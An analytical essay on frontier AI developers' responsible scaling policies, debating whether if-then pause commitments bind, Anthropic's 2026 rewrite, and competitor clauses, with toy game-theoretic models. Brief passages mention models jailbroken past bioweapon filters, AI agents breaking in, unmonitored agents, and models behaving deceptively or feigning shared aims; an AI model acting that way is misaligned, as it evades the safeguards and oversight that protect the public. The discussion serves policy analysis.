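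There is good evidence that this has an effect. Bowman and colleagues reported that writing the pilot and working with reviewers led Anthropic to substantially revise its threat models and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because it was preparing material for METR. The August report also contained embarrassing admissions that would not have shown up in any score. Anthropic had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and had once failed to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote that he had been wrong and that Anthropic had disclosed a good deal it did not have to.

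Outside criticism therefore seems to improve both the safeguards and the public's knowledge of the risk, which a test score would not do. But it has not stopped any work, whereas a failed test can if the developer has promised to stop when a model fails. A rule could combine the two, for example by requiring an outside reviewer to accept the case before large-scale internal use begins.

The scrutiny also depends on access, which Anthropic largely controls. According to thezvi, METR has since questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report while affirming that the risk is low. But the policy did not require an outside review of the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for one but had not done so when Anthropic published the report.

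## Does "if-then" amount to "then continue"?

Anthropic does not appear to have ever announced a halt required by one of its if-then commitments. Critics predicted this in 2023, arguing that "if-then" amounts in practice to "then continue" because the company making the promise controls everything that could lead to a stop. Defenders replied that the company promises a pause with a clear end, and that it keeps its word if it prepares early enough never to need the pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, one of the main defenders, wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He concluded that companies should stop implying they would, which the critics took as confirmation of their view.

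### What an if-then commitment rules out

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote responsible scaling policies, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, and in 2023 he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He set out the general idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His summary of it a few months later included the promise that "if needed, we'll delay AI deployment" (Karnofsky 2024).

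An if-then commitment rules out having a model with the specified capability but without the required safeguard. The developer can comply by finishing the safeguard first, or by not building or using the model until the safeguard is ready. A developer that finishes the safeguard first continues without interruption, as the people who designed these policies intended, so "then continue" fairly describes what a well-prepared developer does. Critics make the stronger claim that a developer will never have to wait.

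The if-then form was meant to attract people who disagree about AI. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and that nobody could have sufficient protections ready by then. Other people thought these risks were far-fetched, or manageable, or less important than staying ahead of other countries. He thought people with all these views could agree that developers should pause under certain conditions, and hoped this agreement would lead to regulation.

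Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger made a bolder claim in the title of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He found calls for a pause nebulous and preferred what he called evaluation-gated scaling, in which a developer may train larger models only if its tests show that this is appropriate. He argued that people who want a pause presumably have some idea of what should end it, so they should campaign for developers to write that condition into their policies.

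One commenter objected that pause advocates had been specific, since an open letter that year had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Defenders of responsible scaling policies asked what would happen after that. The commenter accepted that a detailed plan for ending the pause might look much like a responsible scaling policy, but still wanted a moratorium until such policies were widely accepted internationally. The two sides could therefore agree on how a pause should end but disagree on whether developers should keep scaling while the details were worked out.

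### The argument that the promise is empty

The critics' case has four premises, which different people contributed:

- The developer writes the condition, so it can choose one that it expects to meet.
- The developer can meet the condition on its own schedule.
- The developer judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
- The developer may rewrite the rule.

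Critics say that if all four premises are true, the rule never stops a developer from doing what it wants. Defenders mostly accept the premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because a developer that could escape a rule may still find escaping it too costly or embarrassing.

### A condition the developer writes itself

In 2023 a commenter called Akash complained that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions it would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would let it resume. Hubinger answered that the conditions "are very clear" and accused him of not reading the policy. He pointed to Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. Hubinger agreed that the conditions were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

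Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong, had a narrower complaint. He said Anthropic had promised only to implement certain safety measures before continuing, and was confident it could, so nothing discovered about a model could force the company to stop. For ASL-4, the next level up, Anthropic had promised only to write conditions later. Another critic imagined that Anthropic could satisfy this promise merely by publishing a post that defined ASL-4, announcing that it would use an improved version of its existing training method, and promising better security. The critic suggested a firmer security condition, under which an independent team would have to confirm that a state could not steal the model for less than a stated sum.

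Defenders replied that nobody could write good conditions for models that did not exist yet. Hubinger said researchers already knew how to test models for capability but not for safety, and he thought it reasonable to settle the capability tests first. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped refine the idea, praised Anthropic for naming concrete test results that would trigger stronger protection, but he called the tests extremely rough and asked for more detail about ASL-4. He valued a published policy partly because the public could see its flaws and press for a better one.

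Developers have not always chosen easy conditions. Anthropic set some security requirements that were easy enough to meet before it needed them, so they did not cause a pause. It also required protection against states, which was so hard to achieve that it later withdrew the requirement.

### A condition the developer can meet on time

Habryka dismissed Anthropic's security conditions as a checklist, and Hubinger replied that they at least set the order of events. Habryka compared the situation to OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research while training its next model. He said the promise required OpenAI to give something up, but that calling it a commitment to pause conditionally would be misleading.

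Two other commenters discussed whether an easily met condition should be called a pause. One said that a developer under these policies pauses until it meets the standard and need not pause at all if it meets the standard soon enough, which gives it a reason to install the protections quickly. The other accepted this definition but said that if a company says "we will do X before we keep scaling", and X is fairly easy, describing it as having "committed to pause" would be technically accurate but misleading, because people would expect something much stronger.

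The second commenter has a good point. Policymakers were among the people hearing the phrase "conditional pause", and they wanted to know how likely a stop was, but the phrase covers everything from a near certainty to almost no chance. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security conditions would make Anthropic pause. To put a number on it, he and Habryka set up a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions. At one point the market price implied a 35% chance of a pause of a month or more. Given those odds, Habryka's dismissal looks overconfident for the time, though "Anthropic has committed to pausing" would still have given most listeners the wrong idea.

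### A developer that judges itself

Karnofsky's account is the most useful evidence on how a company judges its own models, because he defends Anthropic and saw the process from inside. He writes that under the 2025 policy, declaring that a model had crossed the higher threshold for weapons or for AI research could have been extremely damaging to the company, since it would have had to pause or slow down alone, with little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wishes it had not been under that pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists this perverse incentive among the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy.

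Anthropic responded by removing the halt, so that an unwelcome judgment would have less severe consequences. Karnofsky argues that it is easier to be honest in a risk report when a particular conclusion does not trigger an unreasonable penalty. He is probably right, but critics can agree with him and still object that the halt can no longer stop anyone. Anthropic could instead have kept the halt and let someone else make the judgment.

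Karnofsky's remarks on outside review suggest why Anthropic did not do this. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and if its verdict were unfair, Anthropic could not easily argue about confidential details in public. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, so a reviewer without conflicts of interest is hard to find. Government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. Christiano wrote in 2023 that outsiders would need audits and staged attacks to have confidence in Anthropic's security, and that to his knowledge nobody had yet worked out how to do them. These obstacles made an independent judge difficult to arrange in early 2026, but developers had already had more than two years to arrange one.

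Self-judgment makes a rule unpredictable but not always lax, because a developer can also err towards caution. thezvi expects that if a model obviously poses the risk a threshold was meant to detect but technically stays below it, Anthropic or another leading developer will treat the threshold as crossed. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release.

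### How long would the pause be?

The length of a conditional pause depends on two dates. If C is the month in which the model reaches the capability and S the month in which the safeguards are ready, then:

length of pause = the larger of 0 and S − C

Suppose Heron's developer starts work on the model and its safeguards in month 0, and Heron will cross the threshold in month 12. At ordinary effort the safeguards take 18 months, so the developer has to pause for six months. If it rushes, they take 11 months and are ready a month before Heron crosses the threshold, so the developer doesn't pause.

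The developer can also change the result in other ways, and each premise of the critics' argument corresponds to one of them. The table adds four variations to the two basic cases.

| What the developer does | Safeguards ready | Threshold crossed, as the developer declares it | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on safeguards at ordinary effort | Month 18 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Rushes the safeguards | Month 11 | Month 12 | None |
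| Rushes, but starts in month 4 | Month 15 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Slows Heron's training until the safeguards are ready | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| Declares the crossing three months late | Month 18 | Month 15 | 3 months, after 3 months of unprotected work |
| Replaces the standard with one that takes 12 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |

An outsider who knows only that the developer did not pause cannot tell whether it worked unusually hard on safety, slowed its own model, or lowered the standard. If it slowed the model, the rule did hold it back, though nobody would record that as a pause.

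Automated research makes both dates harder to predict. If Heron's predecessors speed up the work on Heron so that it crosses the threshold in month 8 instead of month 12, even a developer that rushes has to pause for three months. The same systems might also speed up the safeguards, and there would be no pause if the safeguards were ready by month 8. But the systems would help more with writing software than with building a secure data centre or gathering evidence about how a model behaves over time. A developer that had planned for no pause could therefore have to pause for several months because its research went faster than expected.

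### What a pause of zero proves

A defender of the commitment would call the developer that rushed a success, because it has its safeguards seven months earlier than it otherwise would have and lost no time on the model. A critic would say that the developer did what it wanted throughout and that the commitment was empty. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the disagreement is about what the rule was for.

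Karnofsky says the main purpose was always to create what he calls a forcing function, a pressure that makes a company do something it would otherwise postpone. If a company has said publicly that training a certain model isn't safe without certain protections, it will try hard to have them in time. One reason is that, under the formula, each month by which the company brings the safeguards forward shortens the pause by a month, until there is no pause. But Karnofsky doesn't think the threat of a pause is essential. He thinks most of the pressure came from having a goal that everyone in the company knew leadership supported, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance, and from the embarrassment of missing it. He also wanted the policies to serve as a trial for future regulation and to build agreement about the risks. He lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal".

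If the purpose was to force early work on safety, the rule should be judged by what the developer would have done without it. Karnofsky believes that without the rule, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to weapons-related jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to fit them into the product, and other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Teams also had to decide which customers deserved exemptions and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. Karnofsky thinks a goal that needs so many busy people usually fails unless the company has made it a public priority. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

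Habryka doubts that the result amounts to much. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he estimated that about ten hours of effort was enough to jailbreak basically any current model. Other commenters pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's promise did not cover at the time. The testers who had published the example acknowledged the mistake, but added that they had later got past the filters for biological weapons too, after about 40 hours of work. They reported that flaw, and it has since been fixed. Forty hours would not deter a determined group, although a monitoring system might notice its many attempts. The rule probably sped up a real safeguard, but how much protection the safeguard provides is still in dispute.

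Another kind of evidence is whether the standard stayed the same as the deadline approached. Karnofsky's account makes Anthropic's late exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025 look more important. He reports that some staff thought they were aiming for security that even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights could not defeat, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If he is right, the stricter standard would have required a pause, or at least a delay, while the looser one required almost nothing. In that case, whether Anthropic paused depended as much on which standard it adopted as on how hard it had worked.

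The two readings lead to different predictions only when a developer cannot finish the safeguards before the capability arrives. A defender who takes the commitment literally expects the developer to stop, and a critic expects it to change the rule. Habryka says he told Anthropic employees and others that the company could not achieve protection against states and would change that requirement before it had to comply, and that nearly all the employees dismissed this. Anthropic did change it, in February 2026. This is the closest thing to a decisive test so far, and the critics' prediction was correct. But it is one decision at one company, made before any model had crossed the threshold, so nobody has seen what a developer would do once a halt was due.

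If developers published the dates when they started each safeguard, first saw warning signs in their tests, and changed any standard, outsiders could tell which row of the table applied. Even Hubinger did not know whether Anthropic would announce an internal pause.

### When no effort is enough

The forcing function works best when extra effort can prevent a pause. Suppose instead that the safeguards take ten years at ordinary effort and seven when rushed. With Heron due in month 12, the developer would face a pause of nine years, or six if it rushed. No company would expect to survive even the shorter pause, so the developer's strongest incentive is to change something else, such as the date on which it declares the threshold crossed, the definition of the safeguards, or the rule itself.

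Karnofsky describes something similar at Anthropic. Its leadership saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon. This experience is why he prefers achievable goals. He gives the example of a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal record than when chasing the world record.

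This is a good argument against using an impossible safeguard to motivate staff, but a weaker one against the halt. If the safeguard is what would make a model safe, and nobody can build it in time, the model will be unsafe when it arrives, which is when a halt matters most. Christiano accepted this in 2023, writing that if protective measures did not improve, the question would be when developers should pause, not whether.

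Evidence about misalignment poses a different problem, because nobody can say when it will arrive. Engineers know roughly what a secure data centre requires, so S may be late but it exists. Karnofsky points out that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand. A developer that stopped short of those systems might wait indefinitely without learning what it needed to know. When critics proposed in 2023 that developers should have to prove safety before they scale, one defender of the policies similarly argued that the evidence might only come from the scaling that the rule forbids.

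Critics answered that ignorance is a reason to stay paused. One commenter argued that good results on every test anyone has thought of are not enough, because the fatal problem may be one that nobody thought of. The commenter said developers who cannot estimate that risk should wait until they can, but expected them to leave this requirement out of their policies because nobody knew how to test for it. Hubinger hoped that researchers would learn to test whether a developer understands its model well enough to notice such problems. He acknowledged that his plan would not work if they never did, and challenged critics to describe a path to safety that did not depend on solving an open problem.

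A developer may spend a long time unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, a situation Karnofsky calls the grey zone. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk of weapons assistance was high, despite considerable work, including a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky thinks the people who designed these policies, including himself, were wrong to imagine a single line that a developer would visibly cross.

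When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the effect of an if-then commitment depends on its default. If the developer has to treat an uncertain model as over the threshold, it stays paused while the uncertainty lasts, unless it has the required safeguards. If the developer has to act only once it has determined that the model is over the threshold, it continues while the uncertainty lasts. Anthropic used the stricter default until February 2026 and now uses the looser one. For a threshold that is hard to measure, such as automated research, the default probably matters more than whether the policy contains the word "pause".

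### A rule the developer can rewrite

Habryka returned to the 2023 exchange after Anthropic published its new policy. He argued that nobody has committed to pausing under some condition if they can change the commitment whenever they like. He imagined a website that tells users it has committed never to share their private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. The users would not be satisfied to hear that the policy had always allowed amendments. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a claim that the text was unclear, that the text had been clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question.

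Hubinger is right on the narrow point, but the wider context favours Habryka. Akash had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and a company's power to amend its rule is relevant to that. Habryka also reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. The company's public statements had encouraged it. In 2023 Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. That is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's statement that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He was not working for Anthropic at the time, so he may be describing his own aims accurately while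 the company advertised something else.

However, changing the rule took a year from when Karnofsky began to push for the rewrite in February 2025, and he calls the process long and effortful. Anthropic also had to defend the change in public. So a rule of this kind has some force. A developer will probably obey it when pausing is less of a burden than the delay, argument and embarrassment of rewriting it. That could be true of a pause of a few weeks or months, but it is very unlikely for one that lasts years. If the safeguards for automated research take years, "then continue" is a good prediction for this threshold, though it may be too cynical about easier ones.

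Defenders never claimed that voluntary promises would be enough. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected them to be insufficient and that these policies were a first step for developers who cared about safety. Christiano wanted regulation and eventually international coordination, and thought published policies would make both easier. He estimated that very good policies, if everyone implemented them effectively, might cut the risk tenfold but still leave too much. Regulation would have stopped developers from rewriting their own rules, and perhaps from judging themselves. A later reader of Hubinger's essay concluded that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", but that the same policies might be if international regulation enforced them.

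That regulation did not come. Karnofsky notes that some of the most promising laws require developers to have a safety policy, but he knows of none that comes close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Hubinger now says that his original argument depended on governments turning the policies into law, and that this has become extremely unlikely, so people should expect less from the policies. He thinks Anthropic's new version aims at transparency instead.

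The two sides therefore agree about much of what happened in February 2026 but disagree about how to judge it. Habryka calls the rewrite a meaningful breach of a promise. He says the promise also did harm while it lasted, because people who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China assumed that leading companies could keep their weights from Chinese spies. Karnofsky thinks the rewrite fixed a design flaw. He thinks that if Anthropic had waited until the last moment, other developers would have learned that they can scrap such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. An earlier change at least came with reasons that people could examine. Anthropic also argued that it should not stop while rivals continued, and that argument would apply to any halt, however well written.

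A rule can also loosen without anyone editing it. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions for pausing that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as an AI system behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now met or nearly met every condition, so developers should pause as if they had promised to. Such conditions are easier to pick in hindsight, and a defender could reply that some of them turned out to be poor signs of catastrophe. But developers would have said the same about a written condition they no longer liked, and the essay shows how quickly an alarming result can become familiar.

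thezvi made the most general prediction in August 2026. If a leading developer has a model that technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He does not want rules that nobody can ever relax, since developers would then write only lenient ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a model is about to trigger one, and he wants companies to bear some real costs for keeping a rule even when they have come to think it foolish.

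Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its automation threshold counts somewhat against his prediction, because the company could have rewritten the definition again and did not. The declaration also fits Karnofsky's claim that companies find it easier to be candid when candour does them less harm. But it was an easy test, because less than nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped the rules under which such a declaration might have required it to stop.

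## Should a developer stop while its rivals go on?

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to do less if others do less. Anthropic's argument may well hold when rivals are close behind and much less careful. But a developer often can't tell whether its rivals are, and it profits from assuming they are.

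### The competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards or halt depend on what other developers do. METR's 2023 proposal contained one, and Karnofsky suggested another in his 2024 paper for Carnegie. Under his version, a company could stop keeping its commitments if a developer that did not share them was close to building more capable models.

Anthropic's clauses are in an appendix that has kept the same three scenarios since February. The first applies if Anthropic has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, meaning one over the automation threshold, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

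If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument, it promises to do at least as well as they do and to delay until it can. If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These scenarios leave out the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one cannot show that its models are safe. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario applies.

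The November filing that Zinner quotes shows how narrow the lead clause is. Since Anthropic relied partly on forecasts, it could arguably say that a highly capable model was imminent. But it would also have needed clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, and OpenAI had announced its automated research intern two months earlier.

OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which would let it avoid safeguards it would otherwise owe. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

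The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little risk, so OpenAI could loosen its safeguards a good deal and still meet the condition. However, the clause applies only when a rival releases a system, so a rival that used its own version of Heron in-house to speed up research would not trigger it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting the whole framework since August, so the wording may change.

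Google DeepMind's statement is the loosest. The February 2025 edition of its framework said that some of its measures do much less good if only one developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not say what evidence it would use to judge whether they had.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses have opposite effects when the developer knows nothing about its rivals. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it has confirmed that a rival's release changed the situation. Anthropic may continue, because its duty to delay begins only when it has evidence about its rivals.

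### The case for continuing

The argument for continuing is that rivals will not slow down when one company does. The company that halts would fall behind and lose its influence over customers, governments and the rest of the industry, along with its ability to do safety research on the best models. The rivals that overtook it would be less careful, so the total risk would rise. In the February policy, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

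Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks that slowing down alone would have been a bad idea for Anthropic even if it could have kept its old promise. He says slowing down might make sense if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, but he considers that implausible. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". They would probably also find it easier to raise money and hire.

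He also doubts that a pause would work as an alarm. He thinks a company that stopped during the grey zone would look deluded, and people would take less notice the next time. He adds that a company proposing a truce is more credible when it is winning.

Karnofsky says, though, that he mainly wanted the rewrite to fix design flaws, and that neither a belief that current models were dangerous nor fresh disappointment about regulation prompted it. Rivals alone would not have required a rewrite in February, because Anthropic could have kept the promise and invoked an exception when a careless rival caught up. Karnofsky concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he thinks staff would have been working from two incompatible plans in the meantime.

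He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and he has a private document describing them, which he may publish in some form. He does not want a commitment to pause, because he has little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances well in advance. He also wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked achievable.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gives three reasons, which are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals. He does want the industry to slow down, and he has proposed legislation to bring that about.

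In the same sentence, Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not make this conditional on what rivals do. Taken seriously, this limits the argument from rivals even for him, since stopping would leave AI development to the authoritarian states he is worried about. But this is one sentence in an essay, and he does not say what evidence would convince him that AI could not be built safely.

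### How people took the dropped pause

Press coverage in February concentrated on the new condition. Semafor's headline was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and that of Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was *The end of voluntary pauses*. Both reported that Anthropic would no longer necessarily pause for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over its rivals. GovAI also listed worry about falling behind among Anthropic's reasons.

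Critics asked whether Anthropic's promise had ever depended on rivals. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Habryka replies that Anthropic employees had told him only that the policy might change as the company learned more, which is very different from a policy that applies only if others adopt it. The policy's wording gives him some support. In 2025 Anthropic introduced it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and its summary did not mention competitors at that point. The exception appeared later in the text.

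Another commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for the lack of regulation. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the political climate as fixed, because large AI companies help shape it.

Transformer's headline was right about promises, but it was premature about pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had also postponed a training run. No competitor clause appears to have required either company to take these steps.

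### Would rivals really go on as before?

Amodei gives a reason to doubt the first step of the argument. He acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company can pull others towards better practices but being ahead also "accelerates the field". If a leader speeds up other companies by showing them what is possible and giving them something to copy, those companies should slow down somewhat when the leader stops.

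Suppose a developer with a six-month lead halts for a year. Its closest rival catches up in six months at its usual pace, then slows to half that speed because it no longer has a leader to follow. At the end of the year, the most advanced model is three months of ordinary progress beyond the point where the leader stopped, compared with twelve if the leader had continued. If the rival never slowed, the model would be six months beyond that point. In both cases the leader loses its lead, but the world gains six to nine months to prepare.

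The time a developer gains by stopping depends on its lead over its rivals. If it is level with them, it gains almost none unless they slow down too. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to make a halt conditional on a "significant lead". Ending the halt as soon as the lead has gone is harder to justify, because Anthropic's own model is as dangerous as before.

### Would the company lose its influence?

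A company can halt briefly without losing its influence. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for several months in 2026, and in November it still had what UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) calls a record stock market debut. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. He believes that the "Race to the Top", his name for getting other companies to copy good practices, still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

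A pause of several years is different, and nobody has tested one. The worry that a pause would hold back safety research is easier to answer, because a developer can stop training larger models and still let its safety researchers study the ones it has. Those researchers would eventually fall behind, though, if rivals built systems that fail in new ways.

A halt might also increase a company's influence by prompting others to act. Events in 2026 give this idea some support. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, and in September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks.

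However, the companies' agreement followed a break-in by AI agents that everyone could see, so it does not refute Karnofsky's prediction about a pause based on ambiguous evidence. The government did not follow the companies, and President Trump rejected calls to slow down because he thought China would get ahead.

### Are the rivals really less safe?

Any developer can believe that it is safer than its rivals and use that belief to justify continuing. If two rivals both do this, at least one of them is wrong about being safer.

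Developers also know little about one another. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, or how capable their unreleased models are. He uses this to argue against a stricter clause, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking some precaution. The same uncertainty is equally a reason not to be confident that the competitors are worse. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, but it sets no comparable standard of evidence for continuing.

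Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain a decision to continue only if it judges that the risk from the whole industry's systems is high and relies partly on its rivals' risks to justify continuing. Its risk report must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its rivals, and explain how the comparison affected its decision, what good will come of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This makes the reasoning visible, but the company still decides whether the risk is high enough to trigger the requirement.

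That decision is hard to make impartially. A halt costs the company and its shareholders a great deal, while a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people, so even an honest executive has reasons to find the case for continuing persuasive. In November Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one. UNN reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the shorter wait to investors' demands and competition. Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

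Companies can also have a self-interested reason to call for stricter safety. InfoCom reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that such calls could help the leading laboratories keep their lead by letting them write everyone else's rules. But a conclusion that serves a company's interests can still be true, and METR, a non-profit with no models to sell, also allowed an exception for rivals in 2023.

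### Two developers who would both rather stop

An example with invented numbers shows why two companies that both want to stop may both continue. Ash and Birch are equally advanced, and each has a model over the automation threshold without adequate safeguards. Each cares about its share of influence over AI, out of 100 points, and about avoiding catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 1,000 points:

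score = share of influence − 1,000 × chance of catastrophe

| What they do | Chance of catastrophe | Ash's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 2% | 50 − 20 = 30 | 30 |
| Only Ash stops | 8% | 10 − 80 = −70 | 90 − 80 = 10 |
| Only Birch stops | 8% | 10 | −70 |
| Both continue | 10% | 50 − 100 = −50 | −50 |

Both companies do best if both stop. But if Ash expects Birch to continue, it scores −50 by continuing and −70 by stopping, so it continues. If it expects Birch to stop, it scores 30 by stopping and 10 by continuing, so it stops. Let *q* be the probability, in Ash's view, that Birch will stop. Ash should stop if

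30*q* − 70(1 − *q*) > 10*q* − 50(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is more than one half. Two companies that each put the chance at 40% will both continue, although neither wants to.

In this example, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 8% if Ash stopped alone. Ash continues because it would lose most of its influence by stopping. For Anthropic's argument to apply, the risk would have to be higher with Birch alone than with both developers, so above 10%. That is a much stronger claim than that Birch would carry on without Ash, but it could be true if Ash's presence makes Birch much more careful or if Ash's safety research protects everyone.

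Now suppose both companies adopt Anthropic's clauses word for word. Ash is not in the lead, because Birch already has a highly capable model, so the lead clause does not apply. Birch cannot make a strong argument that its risks are contained, so the matching clause does not apply either. Neither clause applies to Birch, for the same reasons, so both companies continue and have kept their promises.

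A clause like OpenAI's would work better here. If both companies had promised to halt and could resume only after a rival released a dangerous system, both would stay halted until one of them broke its promise or a third company released such a system.

### What verification changes

If Ash and Birch could check each other's training and internal use, each could stop without guessing what the other was doing. In the example this is enough, because neither gains by continuing once it knows that the other has stopped. But checking doesn't start a halt. If both are running at full speed, inspectors will only confirm that they are. To start one, the companies also need to agree on a date, or one has to stop briefly to see whether the other follows.

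Anthropic's wording would only partly let them do this. If Birch stopped before it had built a highly capable model, and Ash could verify that, Ash would have clear evidence of a lead and would have to delay until it could make its safety argument or lost the lead. If both already had such models and Birch proved that its safeguards were strong, Ash would have to match them or delay. But if both had such models and Birch stopped without making a safety argument, neither clause would require Ash to do anything. To cover that case, they would need to promise to stop for as long as the other does.

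Verification is less effective between companies that worry less about catastrophe. If Ash and Birch count a catastrophe as a loss of 500 points, each scores 40 when both stop, but a company that continues alone scores 50. Each is then tempted to cheat, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Quick detection can still keep both companies in the agreement. If the scores are monthly and Birch restarts a month after Ash cheats, Ash gets 50 in the first month and 0 every month after that, instead of 40 every month.

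A company that gives no weight to catastrophe scores 50 whether both companies stop or both continue, so it gains nothing from an agreement to stop. Only outside pressure, such as law, would stop it. Karnofsky seems to have companies like this in mind when he denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Karnofsky regards Anthropic's competitor clauses as a signal of intentions with small benefits and small drawbacks, and writes that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He expects that if Anthropic had strong assurance against catastrophic misalignment, it would say so publicly and offer to share privately any evidence it could not publish. Anthropic says developers under a credible industry-wide regime would not need to protect their weights from one another, so an agreement that each side could check would also make the safeguards less demanding.

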